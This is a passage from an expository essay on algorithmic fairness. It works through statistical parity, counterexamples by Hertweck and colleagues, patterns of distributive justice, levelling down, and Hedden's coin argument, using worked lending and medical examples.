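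An expensive therapy cures the disorder, but only if the mother receives it before the birth. It leaves the child with migraines about once a month, which is far better than having the disorder but worse than being healthy. A harmless test predicts with perfect accuracy which children would have the disorder without treatment, and doctors treat exactly those children. Because the disorder is more common among green children than orange ones, doctors treat green children at a higher rate, which violates statistical parity.

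Suppose there are 1,000 pregnancies in each group, and the disorder affects 30 in the green group and 10 in the orange group. To achieve parity, the doctors could treat 10 in each group and leave 20 green children ill. They could treat 30 in each and give 20 healthy orange children migraines. Or they could treat 20 in each, which leaves 10 green children ill and gives 10 healthy orange children migraines.

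All of these policies make someone worse off and nobody better off. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that no individual has a claim against the perfect predictor, not even a weak one outweighed by other people's interests. Every child who would be ill gets the cure, and every child who would be healthy avoids the side effects, so nobody has reason to prefer a different decision. This argument is contractualist, meaning it tests a rule by the objections each affected person could raise. Utilitarians reach the same conclusion by adding up everyone's welfare, but the contractualist argument doesn't require anyone to lose for the sake of a larger total. The green families still have a very strong complaint about the discrimination and the pollution, but treating fewer of their sick children would not address it.

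A defender of the rule could object that perfect predictors don't exist. Hertweck and colleagues reply that one case is enough to refute a general rule. That is logically correct, but the example would matter less if its lesson depended on perfect prediction, which it doesn't seem to. If the examination missed a larger share of sick children in the green group, green families could now complain that their sick children were less likely to get the cure than sick orange children. That is a difference in true positive rates. Scarcity wouldn't justify requiring statistical parity either. If there were therapy for only 20 of the 40 sick children, a fair lottery among them would on average treat 15 green children and 5 orange ones.

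Another objection is that the therapy isn't good for everyone, while fairness metrics usually concern things that people want. Hertweck and colleagues answer that many familiar decisions can also harm the people who seem to benefit. A student may struggle at a university that is too demanding, and a parolee who reoffends goes back to prison with a worse record. Mitchell and colleagues note that lending to someone who can't repay could hurt their credit score. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) describes a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria because they exclude most Black applicants. If many of the new borrowers then face foreclosure or bankruptcy, they may be worse off than if they had never received the loans. This counterexample is more realistic than the fetal disorder but less certain, because it depends on how many borrowers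 default and how much it harms them.

The reply is compatible with a narrower rule that requires parity only for things that benefit everyone who gets them. Mitchell and colleagues give universal benefit as one reason to compare decisions alone, with avoiding detention and getting into college as examples. Hertweck and colleagues would dispute the college example, and perhaps part of the detention example, but the fetal disorder example doesn't refute the narrower rule.

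### Rescue after a flood

Hertweck and colleagues use their other counterexample to argue that parity can be right without any injustice. After a flood, an algorithm decides where to send drones to save people from drowning. Most of the orange group lives in a dense city, and most of the green group lives in the suburbs around it. A drone is more likely to save someone where people live close together, so an algorithm that maximizes lives saved sends most of the drones to the city. An orange resident might then be ten times as likely to be rescued as a green one.

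Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone needs rescue equally and that, in a matter of life and death, nobody should be held responsible for living in a sparsely populated area. People should therefore have the same prospects of rescue whatever group they belong to. The example draws on Heidari and colleagues' framework, in which statistical parity rests on the premise that everyone is equally deserving. This premise is natural for rescue, though it was implausible for loans.

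They then remove every condition the rule relies on. In this version, people are born with different dispositions to live in cities or suburbs, so the groups don't have equal potential. Nobody was pressured to live anywhere. The groups live apart only because their members slightly prefer neighbours from their own group. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that such preferences can produce segregation over time. Even then, parity still seems right, or at least partly right.

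Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that the flood example is the weaker of the two, and a calculation shows why. Suppose 1,000 people are stranded in the city and 1,000 in the suburbs. There is time for 300 flights, and each flight saves two people in the city or one in the suburbs.

| Policy | Flights (city / suburbs) | Saved (city / suburbs) | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 300 / 0 | 600 / 0 | 600 |
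| Equal flights | 150 / 150 | 300 / 150 | 450 |
| Equal chance of rescue | 100 / 200 | 200 / 200 | 400 |

Giving everyone an equal chance of rescue would save 200 more people in the suburbs than the policy that saves the most lives, but 400 more people in the city would drown. Those 400 have as strong a claim against equal chances as anyone could have. Unlike in the fetal case, where nobody had a claim against the unequal policy, people here have serious claims against every policy. Hertweck and colleagues reply that fairness often conflicts with saving the most lives, and that the best policy lies somewhere between the two. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes parity one consideration among several rather than a requirement.

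The example also supports equality between individuals more clearly than equality between groups. An orange resident of the suburbs is in as much danger as her green neighbours. A programmer could improve the green group's rescue rate by searching for its few members in the city, without helping anyone in the suburbs. Parity between the groups matters here mainly because they live in different places.

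Still, it seems unfair to abandon the suburbs completely, even though no past wrong put anyone there. Eidelson reaches a related conclusion about real societies. Inequality that follows racial lines encourages stereotypes and cuts people off from the contacts through which others find opportunities, and he argues that the case for reducing it would be just as strong if no injustice had caused it.

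The two counterexamples can be reconciled because in both, people with the same need should have the same prospects. Everyone in the flood needs rescue, so this principle produces equal rescue rates for the groups. More green children than orange children need the therapy, so there it produces unequal treatment rates.

### What each person stands to gain or lose

Hertweck and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by suggesting that researchers judge metrics partly by how decisions distribute benefits and harms. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) develops this idea, proposing to compare the consequences of decisions instead of the rates of positive decisions. A decision-maker first settles how benefits should be shared among individuals, then checks whether departures from that ideal fall more heavily on one group. If the ideal is that every sick child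 gets the cure and no healthy child does, the perfect predictor never departs from it, so there are no departures to compare between groups.

Comparing the groups' average welfare would give a different answer. Even with the perfect predictor, 30 green children and 10 orange children have migraines, so the green group is worse off on average. The doctors could equalize the averages only by harming orange children. An auditor therefore has to consider both how each group fares and what the decision-maker could have done for each person.

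Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that we have a moral reason not to compound past injustices. A decision-maker compounds an injustice by basing a decision on it or its direct effects and thereby making the victim worse off. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges a woman more because her partner's abuse raises her risk of dying. The insurer's figures are accurate, but the higher premium adds a financial loss to the harm of the abuse.

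Hellman's principle handles the fetal disorder case better than the parity rule does. The doctors base their decision on an effect of injustice, but the therapy makes the child better off, so they don't compound the injustice. A bank that refuses a single mother a loan may well compound an injustice if unjust social arrangements left her to raise her children alone. But other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound injustice, and Hellman accepts that it may help only applicants who fall just short of the standard. In that case, it would justify approving some borderline applicants but not closing the whole gap.

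The cause of a difference also affects which remedies will work. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two groups of patients who, an algorithm predicts, will benefit less from a scarce drug. In one group, diabetes makes the drug less effective. Poverty and bad food may have caused the diabetes, but giving these patients the drug anyway won't make it more effective. In the other group, the drug works normally, but patients with low incomes and unstable housing miss appointments or can't store their medicine. The hospital can treat these patients if it also provides transport or helps with housing. Injustice lies behind both predictions, but the hospital can remove the obstacle only for the second group.

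Loi and colleagues propose asking whether the evidence would still predict the outcome in a world without the injustice. In that world, diabetes would still predict the drug's effect, but housing would not. When the prediction depends on injustice, they recommend more caution about using the evidence to impose a burden, and see an additional reason to use it to direct help.

A single mother's unpredictable expenses are more like a missed appointment than like diabetes. Mitchell and colleagues note that a borrower's ability to repay may depend strongly on the loan's terms, and that choosing only between approval and refusal leaves out options such as longer loans at lower interest. The bank could let her postpone a payment when her child is ill. In Binns's other version of the story, the clerks already made similar allowances for men.

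## Trading accuracy against equality between groups

A bank can change the terms of a loan, for example by letting a single mother postpone a payment, but many lenders choose only how many people to approve in each group. Computer scientists usually describe that choice as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the outcome, so it depends on whether "the outcome" means the recorded outcome or the real one.

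Suppose the lender in the running example has a predictor that matches the record perfectly. The lender approves the 60 people in group A and the 30 in group B who, according to the record, repay. It could then reach statistical parity by approving 45 people in each group, by cutting A's approvals to 30, or by raising B's to 60.

| Approved (A / B) | Errors by the record | Accuracy by the record | Accuracy if 60 in each group would repay |
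|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 | None | 100% | 85% |
| 45 / 45 | 15 repayers in A refused, 15 defaulters in B approved | 85% | 85% |
| 30 / 30 | 30 repayers in A refused | 85% | 70% |
| 60 / 60 | 30 defaulters in B approved | 85% | 100% |

According to the record, each parity policy makes 30 errors in 200 decisions, the fewest that statistical parity allows. But the errors harm different people. Under 30/30, 30 people in A lose loans they would have repaid, and nobody in B gains a loan. Under 60/60, nobody in A loses a loan, but the lender makes 30 loans to people in B who default. Under 45/45, 15 people in A lose loans they would have repaid, and 15 people in B default.

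If 60 people in each group would really repay, the 60/60 policy makes no errors and the trade-off disappears. The original policy is then inaccurate, because it refuses 30 people in B who would repay. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) caution that any estimate of the accuracy lost to fairness assumes that the ground truth is correct.

The 100% in the last row is also possible only if the lender can tell which people in B would repay. The record lists 70 of them as defaulters, but 30 of those 70 are good borrowers. If the lender picked 30 of the 70 at random, about 13 would repay and 17 would default, and 17 good borrowers would still have no loan. That makes 34 errors, compared with 30 if the lender followed the record. Parity improves accuracy only if more than half of the extra loans go to people who would repay, so the lender needs better information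 about individual members of the group as well as a correct belief about the group as a whole.

### How five patterns of justice rank the policies

Counting errors treats a refused repayer and an approved defaulter as equally bad. To compare the policies properly, we have to say what each outcome is worth. Assume again that the lender earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $300 on a default. Assume also that a repaid loan is worth $500 to the borrower, that a default costs the borrower $300 in fees and damaged credit, and that a refusal is worth nothing. If the record is accurate, the policies have these results:

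| Approved (A / B) | Average benefit in A | Average benefit in B | Lender's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 | $300 | $150 | $18,000 | $63,000 |
| 45 / 45 | $225 | $105 | $10,500 | $43,500 |
| 30 / 30 | $150 | $150 | $12,000 | $42,000 |
| 60 / 60 | $300 | $60 | $9,000 | $45,000 |

A pattern of justice is a rule for judging such a distribution. A utilitarian wants the largest total, including the lender's profit. A strict egalitarian wants the smallest gap between the groups. Someone applying maximin wants the highest possible average for the worse-off group. A prioritarian adds up everyone's welfare but gives extra weight to the worse off; here the sum includes only borrowers, and the worse off get double weight. A sufficientarian wants each group to reach some minimum, here $100.

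The borrower figures are invented and might overstate the harm of a default, since the loan may have helped a family pay its bills through a bad winter. The next table therefore also shows the choice under each pattern if a defaulted loan leaves the borrower $100 better off.

| Pattern | Default costs the borrower $300 | Default leaves the borrower $100 better off |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 60/30 | 60/30 |
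| Strict equality | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Maximin | 60/30 and 30/30 tie | 60/60 |
| Priority to the worse off | 60/30 | 60/60 |
| Sufficiency | All except 60/60 | All four |

When default is harmful, strict equality is the only pattern that ranks a parity policy above the perfect predictor. The policy it favors denies group A 30 good loans without benefiting group B. The 60/60 policy leaves B with an average of $60 and creates the largest gap in the table. When default is mildly beneficial, B's average under 60/60 rises to $180, its highest under any of the four policies, and maximin and priority both now rank that policy first. Utilitarianism does not, because the lender's losses outweigh the borrowers' gains.

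If the law or public opinion requires a parity policy, which one is best also depends on the pattern. With harmful defaults, the total is largest under 60/60 and smallest under 30/30. Prioritarianism reverses that order, with scores per pair of average borrowers of 450 for 30/30 and 420 for 60/60.

The disagreement nearly disappears if the record is wrong, 60 people in each group would repay, and the lender can find them. Then 60/60 gives both groups an average of $300 and the lender $24,000, and it comes first or joint first under every pattern. Strict equality is still the exception, because it ranks 60/60, 45/45 and 30/30 equally.

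Sufficiency can seem arbitrary in the loan example, where nothing special happens at $100. It is more natural when the threshold is a matter of survival. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food to live and have forty units between them. If they share the food equally, each gets four units and everyone dies, but giving five units each to eight of them could save those eight.

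They also point out that an auditor can check equality or sufficiency from the actual distribution alone, while maximin, priority and the largest total require a comparison with what the decision-maker could have done instead. An auditor who sees only the lender's current decisions therefore can't tell whether those decisions satisfy any of these three patterns.

### Utility, groups, claims and pattern

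The ranking above depended on choices about what a loan is worth and whose welfare to compare. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, turn these choices into a general recipe for fairness metrics. The designer specifies four things:

1. The utility of each outcome for the person affected.
2. The groups to compare.
3. The claim differentiator, meaning the feature, if any, that gives some people a stronger claim to the benefit than others.
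4. The pattern of justice.

Let *U* be a person's utility and *J* the claim differentiator. Under the egalitarian pattern, people with the same claim *j* should have the same expected utility in both groups:

E(U | J = j, A) = E(U | J = j, B)

Under maximin, the designer chooses the decision rule that gives the worse-off group the highest expected utility. Under sufficiency, each group's expected utility must reach a threshold *t*.

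All the standard metrics use the egalitarian pattern. They differ in the utilities they assume and in the people they compare.

| Metric | Assumed utility | People compared |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Approval is worth the same to everyone | Everyone |
| Equal true positive rates | Approval is worth the same to every repayer | People who would repay |
| Equalized odds | Approval has one value for repayers and one for defaulters | Repayers with repayers, defaulters with defaulters |
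| Predictive parity (approvals) | Repaying and defaulting have different values | Approved people |

If approval is worth 1 to everyone and refusal 0, a group's average utility is its approval rate, so equal average utility means equal approval rates. If approval is instead worth $500 to everyone, the original lender's 32-point gap in approval rates becomes a gap of $160 per person, but equal average utility still requires equal approval rates.

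With the borrower utilities above, approval is worth $500 to some people and costs others $300. Statistical parity therefore no longer equalizes welfare, which is how 60/60 could have equal approval rates but the largest welfare gap.

The claim differentiator matters even more. Equality appeared to conflict with the other patterns because the ranking was based on the premise that everyone has the same claim to benefit from lending. If only people who would repay have a claim, the comparison is between repayers in A and repayers in B. The perfect predictor gives each of them $500, so it satisfies strict equality as well, and none of the five patterns gives a reason to reject it.

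Baumann and colleagues use the framework to show what a bank assumes when it equalizes true positive rates for men and women. It assumes that a loan benefits every applicant equally, that people who would default have no claim worth considering, and that equality is worth having even if it makes both sexes worse off. They think a reasonable person could dispute each assumption. Heidari and colleagues' earlier framework also makes claims explicit, but equality is the only pattern it allows, so it can't be used to express doubts about the last assumption.

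The worked example is a cancer drug. A patient who tolerates it is cured and loses nothing. An untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life over the next year, and a patient who suffers side effects loses 0.8. The drug is therefore worth taking only if the chance of tolerating it is above 50%, which is also the hospital's cutoff. Minority patients tolerate it less often, so the hospital treats a smaller share of them. To equalize treatment rates, it would have to treat minority patients with, say, a 30% chance, who would expect to lose 0.56 years instead of 0.4. It might also refuse majority patients with a 70% chance, who would lose 0.4 years instead of an expected 0.24, leaving both groups worse off.

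The result depends on the hospital's cutoff matching the patients' own break-even point. If the hospital treated only patients above 70% to save money, extending treatment to minority patients between 50% and 70% would make them better off. Maximin would then also favour a higher treatment rate for the minority.

### The utilitarian case for a single threshold

A utilitarian would approve a loan when its expected value to the lender and the borrower together is positive. If *p* is the chance of repayment and defaults are harmful, that value is 700*p* − 600(1 − *p*), so the cutoff is a *p* of about 46%. A lender that counted only its own profit would set the cutoff at 60%. Neither calculation includes the applicant's group, so in both cases the same cutoff applies to everyone.

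*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument about defendants awaiting trial. In its model, detaining someone with a probability *p* of committing a violent crime has a value of *p* − *c*, where *c* is the harm done by one detention, expressed as an equivalent number of violent crimes. The rule with the largest total value detains everyone whose risk exceeds *c*. Suppose a court detains one defendant with a 20% risk and releases another with a 40% risk. Swapping them would prevent 0.2 more violent crimes on average, with the same number of people detained.

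Statistical parity and equal false positive rates, like equalized odds, usually require separate thresholds for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the downside of these rules with ProPublica's Broward County data. They took 3,377 black and white defendants, trained a new risk model without race as an input, and assumed that the court would detain 30% of the defendants. They then compared each fairness rule with a single threshold.

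| Rule | Detainees a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold, however, detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who, according to the data, did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones.

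These differences could arise even if the groups had the same average risk, because a group with more people at both extremes will have more people above a high threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore make a strong case that detention rates and false positive rates are poor evidence that a court applies different standards to different races.

A single threshold is a weaker defence of the system as a whole, because it can be no fairer than the scores it is applied to. The same paper describes a hypothetical official who wants to release all white defendants. In both races 20% of defendants reoffend, and the threshold for detention is a 30% risk. The official uses criminal records to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant the average score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet the official detains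 only black defendants.

The estimates of extra crime also use rearrest to measure offending, and the model counts only immediate effects. It assumes that detention harms everyone equally, though losing a month's wages is a greater hardship for some people than for others. A prioritarian could give the detention of someone from a worse-off group one and a half times the usual weight. With *c* at 20%, that person's threshold would become 30%. A group-specific threshold would then be optimal, though a full calculation would have to give victims from that group the same extra weight. The numbers measure the losses from each metric in utilitarian terms, and other patterns would weigh those losses differently.

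### Levelling down

Under the 30/30 policy, the lender achieves equality by making group A worse off without helping group B. Philosophers call this levelling down. The usual objection to strict egalitarianism is that it implies such a change is an improvement in at least one respect, even though it benefits nobody.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness software routinely reduces gaps between groups by making results worse for the better-served group. For example, a screening system might detect 80% of future lung cancers in white patients and 60% in black patients. The designers could lower the threshold for black patients until the system detects 70% of their cancers, beyond which it would raise too many false alarms. They could still close the remaining gap by missing more cancers in white patients. A report that gave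 only the difference in detection rates would show this as a complete success.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to the way designers select models. A parity metric requires equal rates across groups but doesn't specify what the rate should be. Approving everyone satisfies statistical parity, and so does approving no one. Designers set the rate by choosing the most accurate model that satisfies the metric. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. So the software changes some uncertain rejections to approvals in the disadvantaged group and some uncertain approvals to rejections in the advantaged group.

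They observed this pattern in sample code from AI Fairness 360 and from Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit. The disadvantaged sex gained on the chosen measure and the other sex lost. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove levelling down, since the losses might have been necessary for the gains. They therefore ran a further test on census data, requiring a minimum rate of positive predictions in each group instead of equal rates. Women's rate rose to match men's, while men's stayed the same. Overall accuracy was lower than under ordinary statistical parity, so the men's losses under parity had kept accuracy higher but had not been needed to raise women's rate.

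The dataset makes this less compelling as a moral example, because the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and people don't benefit from being wrongly predicted to be well paid. In lending, a minimum approval rate of 60% would produce the 60/60 policy. If the record is accurate and defaults are harmful, that policy leaves group B with the lowest average of all. Whether a minimum rate helps therefore depends on which rate it applies to. A minimum true positive rate would be safer here, and the perfect predictor already meets any such minimum.

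*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a deployed system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement about who sees its ads. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it also raised costs for advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The compliance metrics allowed this because they don't require the total number of views to stay the same.

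Hertweck and colleagues note that some defenders of equality, including G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, accept that levelling down makes things better with respect to justice, but reply that justice is one value among several. On this view, blinding the sighted would remove an inequality and still be terrible. The reply is consistent, but it doesn't help a designer whose software weighs only parity and accuracy.

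Levelling down can also serve a purpose beyond equality itself. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. The aim was to extend marriage to everyone, and gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. Jackson, Mississippi, also treated everyone alike when it closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them, but its aim was to prevent Black and white residents from sharing them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified in cases like Benton County's. They doubt that this justification applies to much fairness software, because its users rarely state any such purpose or check whether parity serves it.

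The most important reply is about scarcity. If a college has a fixed number of places, it can admit more people from one group only by admitting fewer from another. Goethals and colleagues prove that when the number of positive decisions is fixed, doing as much as possible for the worst-off group leads to equality. As long as one group is worse off, the decision-maker can help it by moving a place to it from a better-off group, so the process stops only when the groups are equal. Leaving places empty to achieve equality would still be levelling down.

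With 90 loans to give, this reasoning leads to 45 for each group. But the proof assumes that a group's harm always falls as it receives more approvals. If defaults hurt borrowers, group B's average welfare peaks at 30 loans, and the next 15 lower it from $150 to $105. Moving those 15 loans from A to B would make both groups worse off, even though the lender would still make all 90 loans.

The number of loans also affects how much accuracy a lender loses by enforcing parity. A lender with only 60 loans to make could give 30 to each group, and every borrower would repay. In their experiments, Goethals and colleagues similarly found that enforcing fairness reduced accuracy least when a system selected very few or nearly all of the candidates, and most when it selected about as many as it would have chosen with no limit on the number.

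### Rawls as a guide to the choice

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) draws on Rawls for a theory of how to choose among the five patterns. Decisions about access to positions in society, such as jobs and education, come under fair equality of opportunity, and Buijsman thinks parity metrics usually fit them best. For all other decisions, Buijsman applies Rawls's difference principle, under which the decision-maker should maximize the absolute welfare of the worst off.

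Buijsman's main example is a study of mortgage applications by Leying Zou and Warut Khern-am-nuai. A model trained to be fairer narrowed the difference in approval rates between black and other applicants from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. It approved 12,494 black applicants instead of 4,722, with an average loan of about $164,000 instead of $258,000. Total lending to black applicants rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. But the overall false positive rate rose by 362%. He thinks that many of the new borrowers would have defaulted and that black applicants as a group may well have ended up poorer.

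He treats this as plausible rather than proven, because the study didn't report how the errors were divided between groups. The inference also depends on what the data record. A false positive means a default only if the data record repayment. If they record which applications lenders approved, some of the "false positives" may be good borrowers whom a biased lender turned away.

Buijsman recommends starting with the type of error that most affects people's welfare. In lending, he thinks these are false positives, because defaults are costly. In cancer diagnosis, they are probably false negatives, as long as doctors confirm a positive result before treating anyone. He also argues that "the worst off" may be poor people in general rather than any group that discrimination law protects, so an auditor should also check how a system affects poor people.

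Buijsman's step from identifying the most harmful error to choosing a metric that equalizes it is less secure. The original lender could equalize its false positive rates by using a lottery to raise group B's rate, which would give loans to 20 more people in B who then default. If defaults are as harmful as Buijsman believes, that policy violates the difference principle, even though it equalizes the error he considers most harmful. He partly anticipates this, since he wants the final choice to depend on absolute welfare. But then the difference principle determines the choice, and the metric is only a rough guide in the search for a policy.

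Applying the principle requires estimates of long-term welfare that lenders seldom have. Buijsman accepts this and suggests using the good that the decision distributes, such as loans, as a stand-in. That would be a mistake in the lending example, because once the lender has approved 30 people, more loans to group B lower its welfare.

### The frontier between performance and fairness

A lender can usually settle for partial parity, giving up a little profit for a little more equality. The combinations where it can't improve one without giving up some of the other form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Wilms and Heitz set out to describe this frontier for every possible decision rule, including rules that use group membership. They define fairness using Baumann and colleagues' framework.

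Their method describes each rule by the share of each group it approves at each probability of success. They prove that if a rule isn't a simple cutoff, there is always a way to shift some approvals from one probability level to another that increases the decision-maker's profit and keeps the group's average benefit the same. Every rule on the frontier therefore applies a cutoff to each group, though the cutoffs may differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had proved this for certain metrics at exact equality. The new theorem also covers partial equality, maximin, priority and sufficiency.

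Surprisingly, the best rule sometimes approves people below a certain probability and refuses those above it. This can happen when approval helps some people and harms others, but not under statistical parity, which treats every approval as equally good.

Wilms and Heitz show this trade-off with an invented population and utilities that could describe a medical treatment. The treatment gives a sick patient +1 and a healthy one −1, so it helps on average when the probability of disease is above 50%. The decision-maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses only 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so it wants to treat everyone above 33%. They tested four million combinations of cutoffs to find those with the smallest gap in average benefit between the two groups at each level of performance.

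At one point on the resulting frontier, the decision-maker treats people in one group only if their probability of being sick is above 42%, and treats everyone in the other group. The higher cutoff benefits the first group because it spares people whom treatment would harm on average. Treating everyone harms the second group, which had been better off. To narrow the gap further, the decision-maker keeps treating the second group's healthiest members but starts refusing those most likely to be sick. Rules like this make up most of the frontier, covering every point with a gap below 0.18.

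That is extreme levelling down, and it is optimal only because the fairness score improves whenever the gap shrinks, whatever the cause. Under maximin, the decision-maker would have no reason to harm the better-off group, since that doesn't help the worse-off group. A lender that tried to equalize average welfare could face the same problem. With the borrower utilities above, a loan helps borrowers on average only if their chance of repaying is over 37.5%.

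Wilms and Heitz also compared their frontier with that of an existing algorithm by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, using the same census data on incomes. They estimated each person's probability with a simple model trained on 5,000 people, tried 10,000 pairs of cutoffs, and tested them on 40,222 people. Their frontier was better throughout. The other algorithm had no access to the protected attribute, but when it had to reduce the gap in positive predictions to five points, it behaved as though it used a different, slightly blurred cutoff for each group. It had evidently inferred group membership from other features. Wilms and Heitz call this single comparison anecdotal, but it suggests that leaving out the protected attribute doesn't guarantee that everyone faces the same standard.

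An auditor can use the frontier as a benchmark, because a lender below it could have achieved more equality without losing profit. The auditor needs only the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group to locate it, and this is easier to estimate than each person's probability. The theorem applies to one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't cover equalized odds, which has two conditions.

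But the distributions usually come from the record, so any error in the record carries over to the frontier. In the lending example, an auditor who trusted the record would conclude that moving from 60/30 to 60/60 costs the lender $9,000. If 60 people in each group would repay and the lender could identify them, the same move would earn it $6,000.

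## Whether a statistical disparity can be unfair in itself

An auditor who compares a lender with the frontier treats the gap between groups as a measure of unfairness. Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that almost every such gap studied in the literature can appear without any unfairness. If he is right, failing one of those metrics does not by itself prove unfairness, whatever worldview one holds.

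### People, coins and rooms

Hedden's example uses coins in place of people's characters. Each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

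Suppose each person in two rooms has a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, and room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
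| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor fails ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden collected from the literature, including statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It passes only calibration, because a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room. The impossibility theorems can't explain these failures, since the base rates are equal. The predictor does worse in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads close to 0.5, which makes them hard to predict.

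Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is a necessary condition of fairness. He argues that this predictor is perfectly fair, and that a perfectly fair predictor can't violate a necessary condition of fairness. The second premise is a point of logic, so the argument depends on the first. By "unfair" he means unfair to someone because of their group, and the room doesn't affect anyone's coin or score. He thinks adding prizes and penalties wouldn't change this. A luck egalitarian might dislike prizes that depend on a randomly assigned coin, but could make the same complaint about both rooms.

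Hedden allows that a violation can still be evidence of unfairness, and his own example shows why. If 40 such coins were split randomly between two rooms of 20, the chance of room A getting exactly these coins would be about 1 in 138 billion. His argument requires only that this split is possible, but anyone who found the coins sorted this way would suspect that the sorting had not been random.

### Are people like coins?

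Hedden acknowledges that races and sexes, unlike rooms, have been the basis of oppression and influence what people do and which features a model can use. He replies that one counterexample is enough to refute a general requirement. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept the logic but deny that it tells practitioners much. As Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary of the paper, the coin predictor uses information about one person's coin only, and you could check the coin's label by tossing it a thousand times. A bank can't repeat Rosa's first loan, so it relies on how other borrowers behaved. Judging her by other people's records needs a moral justification, such as preventing a greater harm. Even with that justification, the prediction must also be fair, and the criteria Hedden rejects might be necessary for predictions of this kind.

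In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher answers with another coin case. A factory makes coins in batches, and every coin in a batch has the same bias. Someone predicts how each new coin will land from how earlier coins in its batch landed, and a government uses the predictions to distribute a scarce good that society has decided to allocate by lottery. The predictions now depend on other people's coins and have serious consequences, but the system still seems fair.

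Fleisher's case shows that using other people's data isn't unfair in itself. But all the coins in a batch have the same chance of landing heads, so the label is right for each of them, whereas borrowers with identical credit files don't all have the same chance of repaying. If a batch labelled 0.6 contained equal numbers of 0.9 coins and 0.3 coins, the label would match the average but be wrong for every coin. Hedden excludes this possibility by assuming a perfect record, the strictest form of "what you see is what you get". His example therefore can't be used to answer a critic who objects to unequal error rates because she thinks the record is less accurate for her group.

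### Does calibration survive?

Hedden finds it compelling that fairness requires calibration, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. Without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that people belong to many groups at once. In her example, Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of black people, 80% of white people and 80% of each age group. But it occurs in 92.5% of men, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. Knowing that the scores are calibrated by race and by age is therefore not enough to tell what risk Emily's 8 indicates.

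To estimate one person's chance from group statistics, you have to decide which of her groups is relevant. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibrating the scores within every group would avoid the choice, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because the people any other predictor gets wrong form a group themselves. Hu argues that the other fairness metrics have the same problem whenever someone uses them to show that a system treats individuals fairly.

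This is a good objection to the claim that calibration by race guarantees each person a correctly interpreted score, but a weaker objection to using calibration as a check. A judge who reads every score of 8 as an 80% risk will overestimate women's risk by 12.5 points on average, and a test of calibration by sex would reveal the error. Hu does not rule out this use.

Calibration can also require a predictor to use group membership. Hedden imagines people in two rooms with unlabeled coins. Every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads, and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only calibrated method is to score people by their room. In that case, Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration.

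Fleisher offers a case in which an uncalibrated score seems fair. Black homeowners in a city are more likely to have lead paint, which can poison children and is cheap to remove by comparison. The city gives every house the maximum score of 10 and treats them all. The score is uncalibrated because a 10 means a higher chance of lead in a black family's house than in a white family's, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. A defender of calibration could reply that the score is a decision to treat every house rather than a prediction. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, uses the more ordinary example of hiring without algorithms, where he argues that people don't usually think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias.

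### Unequal error rates as evidence

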